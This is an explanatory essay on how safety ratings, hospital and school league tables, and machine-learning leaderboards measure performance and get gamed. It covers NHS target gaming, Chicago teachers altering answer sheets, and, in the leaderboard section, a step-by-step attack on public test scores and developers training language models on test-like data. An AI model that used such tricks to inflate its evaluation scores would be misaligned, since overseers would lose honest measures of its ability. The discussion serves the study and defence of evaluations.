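The United States government has published crash-test results for new cars since the late 1970s and has rated cars from one to five stars since the 1990s. In the original frontal test, a car hit a wall at 35 miles an hour, faster than the legal standard then required. Sensors in the dummies recorded the forces, and officials used them to estimate the chance of a serious injury. A chance of 10 per cent or less earned five stars. Because the thresholds were fixed, every car could earn five. The government advises buyers to compare frontal ratings only between vehicles of similar weight, because a light car that does well against a wall can still fare worse in a collision with a heavy one.

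American insurers fund a separate organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Since 1995 it has run a test in which 40 per cent of the car's front hits a barrier. Most cars eventually did well, but people were still dying in crashes where only the corner of the car hit a tree, a pole or another vehicle. Such an impact misses the main energy-absorbing beams at the front of the car and can push the wheel back into the driver's footwell.

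In 2012 the IIHS introduced the *small-overlap test*, in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. It first tested eleven luxury and near-luxury cars, and only three rated good or acceptable. Carmakers then redesigned many models, and most of those earned a good rating.

In a study published in 2016, the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that all had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one, a Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating for the passenger. In a Toyota RAV4, the structure came 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's, and the door opened. Some of the others looked the same on both sides but performed differently, so a visual inspection would not have been reliable.

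Seven models cannot show how common the problem was across the market. The IIHS also had some reason to start with the driver's side, since every moving car has a driver and the front passenger seat is often empty. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014. The IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017, and ten of the first thirteen midsize cars rated good. It then required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating for its top award. The earlier improvements on the driver's side were real, unlike Volkswagen's low emissions, which its cars achieved only under test conditions.

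### Ratings and deaths on the road

Crash ratings have an advantage over most rankings because researchers can compare them with deaths. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the American road-safety agency, did this in 1994 for head-on collisions between two cars. When a car with a good frontal score hit one of equal weight with a poor score, the driver of the higher-scoring car was 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die. Careful people may buy safer cars, but comparing two drivers in the same crash removes much of the resulting bias.

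The IIHS has found larger differences with its own tests. Drivers of cars rated good in the 40 per cent overlap test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For the side-impact test, Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund reported in 2011 that drivers of cars rated good were 70 per cent less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 64 per cent for cars rated acceptable and 49 per cent for those rated marginal. All the cars had side airbags, and the researchers allowed for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. The institute was checking its own ratings, but it used government records of deaths.

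European results support the same conclusion. The Swedish researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found in 2002 that, in collisions between cars, the risk of severe or fatal injury was about 30 per cent lower in cars with three or four stars in the European programme than in those with two stars or no rating. They found no such difference for minor injuries, which is consistent with tests designed around serious ones.

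These studies are the best evidence that a public safety ranking can track what people care about. They do not prove that publishing the ratings caused the improvement, since law, new technology and competition also changed cars. Some tests also add less than others. The IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good in its small-overlap test were about 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Most cars already did well in the older tests by then, so there was less to gain.

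### Changing tests, testing in use and checking products already sold

A new test works best when the old one left out a condition that engineers can reproduce. To test the passenger side of a car, for example, a laboratory can repeat the driver-side crash on the other side. In 2021 the IIHS also introduced a harder side-impact test, with a heavier, faster barrier that carried 82 per cent more energy. Only one of the first twenty small sport utility vehicles earned a good rating, although all of them had earned one in the old test. The new test distinguished between cars that the old one had come to rate the same, but buyers could not compare ratings across the two. Makers also start adapting their cars to a new test as soon as its rules appear.

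Testing in ordinary use is a better defence against a product that behaves differently under observation. The test conditions are harder to predict and detect, though a maker can still prepare for the permitted range of routes and temperatures. A maker who chooses the test car can also specially prepare it, so checking cars that customers already drive is stronger. Crash protection cannot be tested this way, so researchers have to rely on accident records, which reflect drivers and roads as well as cars.

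Checking products already sold can also reveal wrong assumptions about how people use them. Neither a new speed pattern nor a test drive could have shown how rarely people charge plug-in hybrids. But these checks come late, and their findings change nothing until somebody acts on them. The ICCT has suggested putting real-world estimates on the labels that buyers see. Díaz and colleagues recommend tightening a maker's CO₂ target in proportion to any growth in the gap between its cars' laboratory and real-world emissions. This would remove the benefit of tuning a car to the laboratory, but a maker would also face a tighter target if its customers drove faster or charged less often.

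The EU had already planned to lower the utility factor in two steps to bring it closer to actual use. On 28 November 2026, a day before the second step was due to take effect, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres (Potter, 2026, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* reports that the Commission wanted to give makers time to invest and to encourage longer ranges. In its draft, the Commission acknowledged a "significant difference" between official and real emissions and promised regular updates from road data after 2030. Member states and the European Parliament could still object.

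## Hospital and school league tables with rewards and penalties

Hospital and school results depend partly on which patients and pupils they take, which staff can sometimes influence, whereas a crash laboratory puts every car through the same test. Governments have still published league tables of both, and some have attached rewards and penalties. Researchers have measured the effects on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania, waiting times in England and school tests in Chicago.

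### Published death rates for heart surgery

In December 1990 the New York Department of Health began publishing death rates after bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It named only hospitals at first, and added surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published death rates for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) describes the two states' reports as the only compulsory public report cards of the time that used more clinical detail than a standard discharge summary.

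A surgeon who takes on very sick patients will lose more of them, so a fair comparison needs *risk adjustment*. A statistical model estimates, from the records of many patients, how likely someone of a given age and condition is to die. Adding up these chances for one surgeon's patients gives the expected number of deaths. A common formula is then:

adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × average death rate

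Suppose the average death rate is 2 per cent, and a surgeon operates on 200 patients who are so ill that the model predicts 8 deaths. If 6 die, the raw rate of 3 per cent looks poor. The adjusted rate is 6 ÷ 8 × 2, or 1.5 per cent, which is better than average.

Risk adjustment can use only what is in the records, which may show that a patient has diabetes but not how badly it has damaged the body. If the model estimates a patient's risk of death at 4 per cent but the surgeon can see that it is nearer 10, accepting the patient adds 0.04 to the surgeon's expected deaths but about 0.10 to the likely actual number. The surgeon's published rate will therefore tend to look better if the patient goes elsewhere. Dranove and colleagues point out two other motives for avoiding sick patients that would remain even with a better model. Weak surgeons may prefer healthy patients because nearly all of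 them survive, which makes it hardest to tell weak surgeons from strong ones. Surgeons who fear ranking last may also avoid any patient whose outcome is hard to predict.

In one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards, and 59 per cent of cardiologists said they had more trouble finding a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on doctors' decisions.

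Supporters of the report cards point to several studies that found fewer bypass patients died in New York after publication began. One of them, by Peterson and colleagues in 1998, found that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.7 percentage points more in New York than elsewhere. Researchers also found that highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained market share, which is consistent with patients and their doctors using the figures.

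### What happened to patients who did not have surgery

Those studies counted only people who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest candidates, the death rate among the rest falls even if treatment hasn't improved. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals had little control over who was in this group.

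The study used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, on about 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. It subtracted the change in other states from the change in New York and Pennsylvania after publication, over the same years, a method called *difference-in-differences*. It gauged how ill patients already were by their hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year.

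By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 per cent less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. A heart attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 per cent, but all the extra operations were performed on healthier patients. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery with a balloon.

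The healthier patients gained slightly. Among the sicker patients, who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with an average of about 9 per cent for all heart attack patients, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point. Deaths among the sicker patients also rose in one version of the analysis, but not in another. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, much as earlier studies had found. The same method therefore shows an improvement or a deterioration depending on which patients the analyst counts.

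The report cards had one of their intended effects, as teaching hospitals began to treat a larger share of the sicker heart attack patients. When Dranove and colleagues compared the two states only with their neighbours, they still found harm to sicker patients, but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant. The drop in operations seems too small to explain the harm on its own. For every hundred sicker patients, there were fewer than two fewer angioplasties but about two more readmissions for heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals had become more cautious and slower with such patients in general, which would be harder to confirm from insurance records. Their data end within four years of the first report card, too soon to show whether weak surgeons would retrain or leave the field.

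### How chance moves a surgeon's rank

Even if risk adjustment were perfect and surgeons refused no patients, a surgeon's position in the table would depend heavily on luck. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) puts surgical death rates at about 2 per cent, so a surgeon who performs 200 operations a year can expect about four deaths. One death more or fewer changes the surgeon's published rate by a quarter.

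A *95 per cent confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 times in 100. For three invented surgeons with similar patients, the intervals are:

| Surgeon | Deaths in 200 operations | Death rate | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| B | 4 | 2% | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| C | 6 | 3% | 1.1% to 6.4% |

A league table would put A first and C last, with three times A's death rate. But a true rate of 2 per cent is inside all three intervals, so the surgeons may be equally good. Overlapping intervals do not settle the question by themselves, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference between A and C:

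0.03 − 0.01 ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 200 + 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200)

The range runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. The formula is only approximate with so few deaths, but the range clearly includes zero, so one year's results cannot show that A is better than C.

If fifty surgeons each performed 200 operations a year and all had a true death rate of 2 per cent, we would expect chance alone to give four or five of them no more than one death in the year, and two or three of them eight or more. A health department that ranked these surgeons, praised the top and investigated the bottom would be acting on luck, and the following year it would mostly find different surgeons in those positions.

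Pooling several years of results narrows the interval, but slowly. Twelve deaths in 600 operations give an interval of about 1.0 to 3.5 per cent. Getting within half a percentage point either side of 2 per cent takes about 3,000 operations, or 15 years' work for this surgeon, and by then the early results are a poor guide to the surgeon's current skill. Even 200 operations can reveal an extreme case. Fourteen deaths would give an interval of roughly 4 to 11 per cent, which would justify an investigation, but samples this small cannot be used to rank the surgeons in the middle of the table.

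### Star ratings and waiting times in English hospitals

Waiting-time figures usually cover far more patients than one surgeon's death rate, so chance affects them less and the main question is whether hospitals record them honestly. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the annual star ratings given to trusts, the organisations that run England's National Health Service (NHS). The ratings began in 2001 and ended with a fifth set in July 2005. Each trust received between zero and three stars based on about 50 kinds of targets, but a few key ones, including waiting times, counted most. Under this system, which Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror", managers of low-rated trusts risked losing their jobs, while successful trusts gained more independence and could keep some of their surpluses.

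Reported performance improved greatly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, and by the spring of 2004 that had fallen to 5.3 per cent. Before the ratings, some ambulance services reached only 40 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. After the government made 75 per cent a key target, the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent.

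Bevan and Hood collected evidence that some of this was gaming. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed a spike at eight minutes with few journeys just over the limit. The trusts also decided for themselves which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50. In emergency departments, waiting times bunched at four hours, though less sharply. Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours, which kept the ambulances from other calls.

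Hospitals also neglected care that the targets left out, as the multitask model of incentives predicts. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care for adults.

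The studies found gaming in between 7 and 33 per cent of the trusts they examined, but it is unclear how common it was overall because nobody audited the data systematically. Some discrepancies may also have innocent explanations. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. Hospitals may have altered records, but patients may also have misjudged the time, and many of the recording systems were old.

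### Comparing England with Scotland

England and Scotland shared a health policy until 1999, when the British government handed control of Scotland's health service to a new Scottish administration. Scotland kept waiting-time targets but, unlike England, did not publish waits for each hospital or threaten managers' jobs. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) used this difference to estimate how the English system affected waits for planned hospital treatment. Relative to Scotland, the share of people on English waiting lists who had waited over six months fell by at least 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The share waiting over a year fell by about 60 per cent.

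The study's most convincing evidence comes from records that hospitals complete when patients leave. Neither government used these records to check the targets, so managers had much less reason to alter them, yet they showed nearly the same result as the published lists. Invented figures therefore cannot explain the fall, at least for planned treatment.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008), by the same researchers, estimated the effect on waits and looked for side effects. It found that the average wait in England fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait exceeded by one patient in ten fell by 55 days. English hospitals admitted about 11 per cent more patients for planned treatment without treating fewer emergencies or sending patients home sooner, and death rates did not rise. A good part of the relative fall came from longer waits in Scotland, so the estimate assumes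 that English waits would otherwise have lengthened too. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's, which supports this assumption.

Propper and colleagues did find that hospitals under pressure took more patients off their waiting lists. They measured pressure as the share of waiting patients who would exceed the waiting-time limit unless treated that quarter. Each extra percentage point led an average hospital to admit about 40 more patients a quarter, remove 14 more from the list and suspend 8 more, which paused their recorded waiting time. Some of the patients removed or suspended no longer needed treatment or were not ready for it. The researchers conclude that the practice was either better management or too limited to affect health overall, but their death rates cover only people whom hospitals treated, so they would not show harm to patients who lost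 their place on the list.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bevan and Hood's strongest examples come from ambulances, emergency departments and follow-up appointments, while Propper and colleagues studied planned admissions. The government was also spending more on the health service, which Propper and colleagues allowed for in their estimates, but they acknowledge that hospitals can probably reorganise more easily when money is plentiful. Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reports that the English NHS was by then missing nine of its eleven waiting-time targets, and recommends basing targets on how much care it can provide.

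### Teachers who changed answers in Chicago

School test results can carry rewards and penalties as large as those for hospital managers. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions merit payments of up to $25,000 for teachers in California schools with large gains. It also mentions that some states made the entire staff of a failing school reapply for their jobs. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) examined whether such stakes led teachers or administrators in Chicago to alter pupils' answer sheets.

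Their method combined two signs of cheating, drawn from the scores and answers of pupils in the third to seventh grades (roughly ages 8 to 13). One was an unexpected swing in a class's scores. If a teacher corrects pupils' answer sheets, scores jump that year and tend to drop back the next, whereas pupils who have learned more should keep much of their gain. The other was a suspicious pattern in the answers, such as many pupils in one room giving the same run of answers. Either can occur without cheating, since a class may have an excellent teacher or may have learned the same mistake, but the two together are harder to explain.

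Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because changing a few answers on a few sheets leaves little trace. Cheating at that rate would barely change the city's average, but it could badly distort a list of the classes with the largest gains, because classes with altered results would be concentrated there.

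The frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Jacob and Levitt warn particularly about "bright line rules", which attach a consequence to a fixed cutoff. If a school escapes a penalty once a set share of pupils pass, altering a handful of answer sheets may be enough to save it. In Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, Levitt says that neither side in the debate over high-stakes tests had worried about outright cheating.

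The algorithm had to be checked because it could lead to false accusations against good teachers. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that in spring 2002 Chicago retested more than a hundred classrooms, chosen with the algorithm's help, under close supervision. Scores fell sharply in classrooms where the algorithm had flagged likely cheating. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains, so the method could distinguish cheating from good teaching.

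### Data, refusals, thresholds and audits

A league table is easier to distort when the organisations it covers, or the government that wants good results, decide what goes into it. Scotland left some patients out of its published waiting lists, such as those who had postponed treatment or had a condition of low clinical priority. In December 2002 this excluded about 30,000 of nearly 109,000 people. On the published figures, Scotland had a smaller share of people waiting over six months than England. When Propper and colleagues added back the excluded patients whose waiting times they knew, Scotland's share was larger than England's from March 2000. Many of the exclusions were probably reasonable, but they made comparisons between the two countries misleading.

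Choosing patients is easier when the table covers an operation than when it covers an illness, because a surgeon can decline to perform a planned bypass but a hospital can hardly turn away someone having a heart attack. Dranove and colleagues therefore suggest reporting results for everyone with a given illness. California and Wisconsin did this, and the study found no robust evidence that hospitals there had shifted treatment towards healthier patients. This is only weak support for the suggestion, because those states used less detailed records and the data included just one year of California's reports.

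A target with a sharp threshold rewards providers for focusing on the cases closest to it. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair that because family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, many would not book appointments further ahead. The limit on waits for planned treatment worked better, partly because it kept falling, from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. A hospital gained little by leaving patients waiting just under one year's limit when they would exceed the next year's, and Propper and colleagues found no cluster of waits just below the limit. Rewarding a low average wait would remove the threshold, but a hospital could then do well while leaving a few people waiting for years.

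Audits matter most when the people under pressure also supply the data. Bevan and Hood argue that English ministers had little reason to look for gaming, since finding it would have spoiled their own success. They recommend independent checks on the data, random visits, and some uncertainty in advance about exactly what inspectors will measure. Statistical screening also helps, but people can learn to avoid detection. An analysis of past death records showed that screening could have identified Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, as early as 1988. Bevan and Hood think he would probably have stayed below the threshold if he had known it. Visits let staff talk to inspectors, who seldom leave American and Australian nursing homes without a useful tip from an employee.

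## Machine-learning leaderboards and the reuse of a test set

Machine-learning researchers have long had somebody else score their work, whereas English hospitals kept the records by which the government judged them. In the *common task method*, an organiser publishes a collection of examples with the right answers, such as photographs labelled with what they show, and every team trains its system on them. The organiser withholds the answers to a second collection, the test set. Teams submit their predictions for the test set, a program scores them, and a public leaderboard ranks the results.

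### From speech recognition to Kaggle

The method grew out of distrust of speech recognition research. In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, wrote that most people working in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", and American funding for it became scarce. When the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) resumed work on speech recognition in the mid-1980s, it made the teams use the same recordings and had a government standards laboratory score the results. The score was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system got wrong, missed or added, divided by the number the speaker said. *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes TIMIT, a speech collection from that period, as one of the oldest benchmark datasets.

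Other branches of machine learning soon did something similar. In the late 1980s a graduate student, David Aha, put several datasets online for anyone to download. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that researchers had long split their data into training and testing parts, but that it was new for everybody to reuse the same datasets to compare methods.

From 2010, teams competed each year to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet failed to include the right label among its five guesses for about 15 per cent of photographs, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best team. Within a few years, most of the field had switched to neural networks. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) traces the history of Kaggle, a website that also opened in 2010 and lets companies and other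 organisations run competitions on their own data.

### The case for the method

The linguist Mark Liberman, who worked on the DARPA programmes, argued that the method protected funders from what Pierce had called glamour and deceit, because persuasive talk cannot lower a measured error rate. In Liberman's experience, errors on a shared task tended to fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through many small improvements. The statistician David Donoho repeats this account in *50 Years of Data Science* and calls the method part of the "secret sauce" of machine learning. It lets many people work on one problem and lets the organiser pick a winner without an argument. Donoho adds that a winning system is nearly ready for use because it has already passed a test, although he mentions the Netflix Prize as an exception.

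Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says that the whole field depends on "one simple trick", splitting the data and letting people compete on the part they have not seen. In an earlier lecture, *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024), Hardt called benchmarks the field's "keystone" but admitted that researchers knew little about them. *Position* (2025), which objects to testing AI with exams written for humans, summarises two advantages that Hardt sees in benchmarks: newcomers face few barriers, and the ranking of models on one dataset often holds on others. The paper accepts the second advantage on the condition, which proved very important, that the models are trained on the same data.

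A contest also changes what people work on. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), a report by the organisers of three contests, observes that researchers writing papers put their skill into tuning methods they invented themselves, while contestants use anything that might win. Good but unfashionable methods can therefore get noticed. But the organisers warn that a contest is not a controlled experiment. The ranking does not show whether the winner had a better method, a bigger computer or more patience.

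### How published scores give away hidden answers

A test set gives an unbiased estimate the first time a team uses it. If the hidden answers are all yes or no, a team can change one of its answers, resubmit, and learn from the new score whether the change was right. Few people would do this thousands of times, but a team that keeps only the adjustments that raise its score also learns a little about the hidden answers, perhaps without realising it. The result is *adaptive overfitting*, in which the system performs better on those particular test examples than it would on new ones.

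Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a much faster way to exploit the scores. In their experiment a contest has 12,000 yes-or-no labels, of which 4,000 determine the public leaderboard. The entrant does not know which 4,000, and doesn't need to. The attack has three steps:

1. Submit many sets of random guesses.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50 per cent.
3. For each example, submit the answer that most of the kept sets give.

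A set of random guesses gets about 2,000 of the 4,000 public labels right, give or take about 32. If the entrant submits 800 sets, about 400 will score above half, and these will average roughly 2,025 right answers, or 50.6 per cent. Each of these sets is barely better than chance, but a majority vote among them is more accurate. If three independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the 400 sets, each right 50.6 per cent of the time, gets about 60 per cent of the public labels right.

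The entrant has gained ten points on the public leaderboard without looking at any of the examples. The same submission still gets about half of the other 8,000 labels right, because the scores contained no information about them. The false gain grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so 200 sets of guesses would have given five points.

Kaggle's main protection is to rank the final entries on the part of the test set that was not used for the public leaderboard. It also limits how often teams can submit and rounds the scores, but when Blum and Hardt wrote, it rounded them to the fifth decimal place. With 4,000 labels, one more right answer raises the score by 0.00025, so the rounding did not hide even that change. The final ranking on fresh labels protects only the awarding of the prize. Benchmarks that researchers use for years, publishing scores as they go, usually have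 no such final ranking.

### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give entrants less feedback. Their Ladder algorithm compares the error rate of each new submission with the team's best published rate. If the new rate is lower by more than a set step, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old rate. For example, if the step is one percentage point and a team's best published error rate is 30 per cent, a submission with an error rate of 29.5 per cent leaves the published rate at 30, and one with an error rate of 28.7 per cent changes it to 29.

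Random guesses now reveal very little, since hardly any of them beat the previous best by a full step. The number of changes is limited too. An error rate cannot fall below zero, so a board with steps of one point can change only about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. From this Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability,

leaderboard error ≤ C × (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

Here k is the number of submissions, n is the number of labels used to compute the scores, and C is a constant. Leaderboard error means the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the published best score and the true error rate of the best submission so far. The guarantee holds even if the entrant designs every submission in response to all earlier scores. With 4,000 labels, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the limit on leaderboard error by about 11 per cent. On an ordinary leaderboard,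 whose error under attack grows with √(k ÷ n), the same increase would multiply the error by ten, unless it reached its maximum first.

The guarantee is more useful for showing how the error grows with the number of submissions than for estimating its size. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 labels, the full version of the theorem guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that the leaderboard is within about 22 percentage points of the truth. The algorithm did far better in Blum and Hardt's experiments. They used a version that sets its step size automatically, based on how much two submissions' errors differ. Even an attack adapted to this version gained no more than the luckiest random guess would.

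They also reran a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions, using the Ladder. The rankings changed little. Two of the top ten entries swapped places on the final ranking, and three changed places on the public one. Most of the top ten were statistically indistinguishable from the leader anyway.

The Ladder has drawbacks. If two submissions disagree on a tenth of 4,000 labels, the self-adjusting version hides any improvement smaller than about half a percentage point, and Liberman credited improvements of that size with most of the progress in speech recognition. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can overfit severely when the test set is small, which is common in medical research. An entrant with several accounts can also collect separate feedback on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that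 the test data needed to keep the error below a given size grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### New photographs for ImageNet

By 2018 researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet photographs for most of a decade, and most papers reported scores on a set whose answers were public. If adaptive overfitting were common, it should have shown up there. To test for it, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs, described in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They searched the photo website Flickr for images uploaded at about the same time as the originals and paid workers to check them under the original instructions.

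This is the replication that Koyejo cites, in which every model lost 11 to 14 percentage points but the order barely changed. AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44 per cent and stayed in 64th place. The leader fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent and came third, though its score was the same, to one decimal place, as that of the new leader. A straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

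A model that scored 80 per cent on the old photographs would score about 68.6 per cent on the new ones, and a model that scored 70 per cent would score about 57.5 per cent, so the gap between them would widen from 10 points to about 11.

This slope is the main evidence against adaptive overfitting. Researchers built the later models after many more rounds of tuning on the old photographs, so overfitting should have made those models lose the most, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for only about one point of the drop. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs were a little harder. When they tested the models on only the easiest images they had collected, the scores returned almost to their old level.

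The finding gives more reason to trust the models' ranking than their accuracy scores. Differences in how strictly a few paid workers filtered the photographs changed accuracy by as much as about five years of research had. A claim that a model beats humans at recognising images could also depend on how strict the filtering was. The wide range of the models' original scores, from 21 to 83 per cent, made the overall ranking easier to preserve. Some of the leading models, whose scores were close, did change places.

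### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Recht and colleagues had to collect new photographs, so they could not completely separate overfitting from a change in difficulty. Kaggle's contests avoid this problem because the organiser normally divides one test set at random into a public part and a final part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

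Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In most of them, the average public score was within two points of the average final score, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Five contests had larger gaps. One of these had not split its data at random, and the others had very small test sets, including one with brain data from only seven people. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but where it appeared in the largest contests, it was about one point. One contest received more than 35,000 submissions without much overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set, and doubt that limiting its reuse does much good.

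Entrants did far less damage than the mathematics allows. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new idea is clearly better than the last are in effect following the Ladder's rule on their own. The number of possible answers may also matter. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a theoretical result that overfitting by reuse is harder when there are many classes, and ImageNet has a thousand.

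Another explanation is that Kaggle awards prizes based on the final score, so an entrant who games the public leaderboard ranks high for a few weeks and then falls. The contests therefore show what happens when people reuse one test set while trying to win on another. They provide much less evidence about developers who benefit from the public score itself.

Large changes in rank at the end of a contest do not prove overfitting, because chance alone can reorder hundreds of teams with nearly equal scores. It can do the same to a ranking of surgeons whose patients die at similar rates.

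### Training on the test task

ImageNet contestants mostly trained their models on the same photographs, so the models were similarly prepared for the test. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some choose data that resembles the tests. A developer might include thousands of multiple-choice questions, none of them from the test, or pick the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this practice from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. They don't consider the practice cheating, and somebody who wants a model that answers questions may well welcome it, but it makes two models hard to compare.

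The researchers tested 56 base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into assistants. They tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that take several steps. Models from after November 2023 beat earlier models trained with the same amount of computing by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same further training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

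That result alone might mean only that the extra training suited older models. Two further experiments make this less likely. In the first, the researchers trained copies of older models on the practice questions, and the gap between these copies and the originals was much like the gap between new and old models. In the second, they changed the form of the questions. Newer models had no clear advantage on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which normally score a model on the answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models pulled ahead. When they scored MMLU by the probability of each continuation, the advantage disappeared, so the newer models had apparently improved at multiple choice but not much in the knowledge being tested.

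Giving the models equal preparation changed their ranking, whereas testing on new ImageNet photographs had not. On GSM8K, the models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. Koyejo therefore treats the ImageNet result as reassuring for a fresh, harder test of the same skill, but not for comparisons of models that have prepared for the test to different degrees.

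Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up. Similarly, the paper proposes giving every model the same practice before the test. This requires computing power and suitable questions, and many tasks lack such questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that needs no separate training data, and reports that it makes the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark agree more closely.

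The better ranking depends on how the model will be used. A firm that plans to train a model further for its own work should probably prefer the adjusted ranking, which compares models after equal preparation. A customer who will use the model as it comes has less reason to discount the developer's preparation, as long as the customer's questions resemble those on the test. If they do not, both rankings may be of little help.

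### The Netflix Prize

A contest can have a well-protected test set, equal data for everyone and a clear winner, and still give the sponsor something it does not want to use. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It published about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, and held back 2.8 million more. About half of these fed the public leaderboard and the rest decided the prize. The metric was the root mean squared error:

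RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Cinematch had an error of 0.9525 stars on the deciding half, so the target was 0.8572. Nearly three years later, the team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.8567. A rival team, The Ensemble, matched that error to four decimal places and led the public leaderboard by 0.0001, but it won no prize because it had submitted 20 minutes later.

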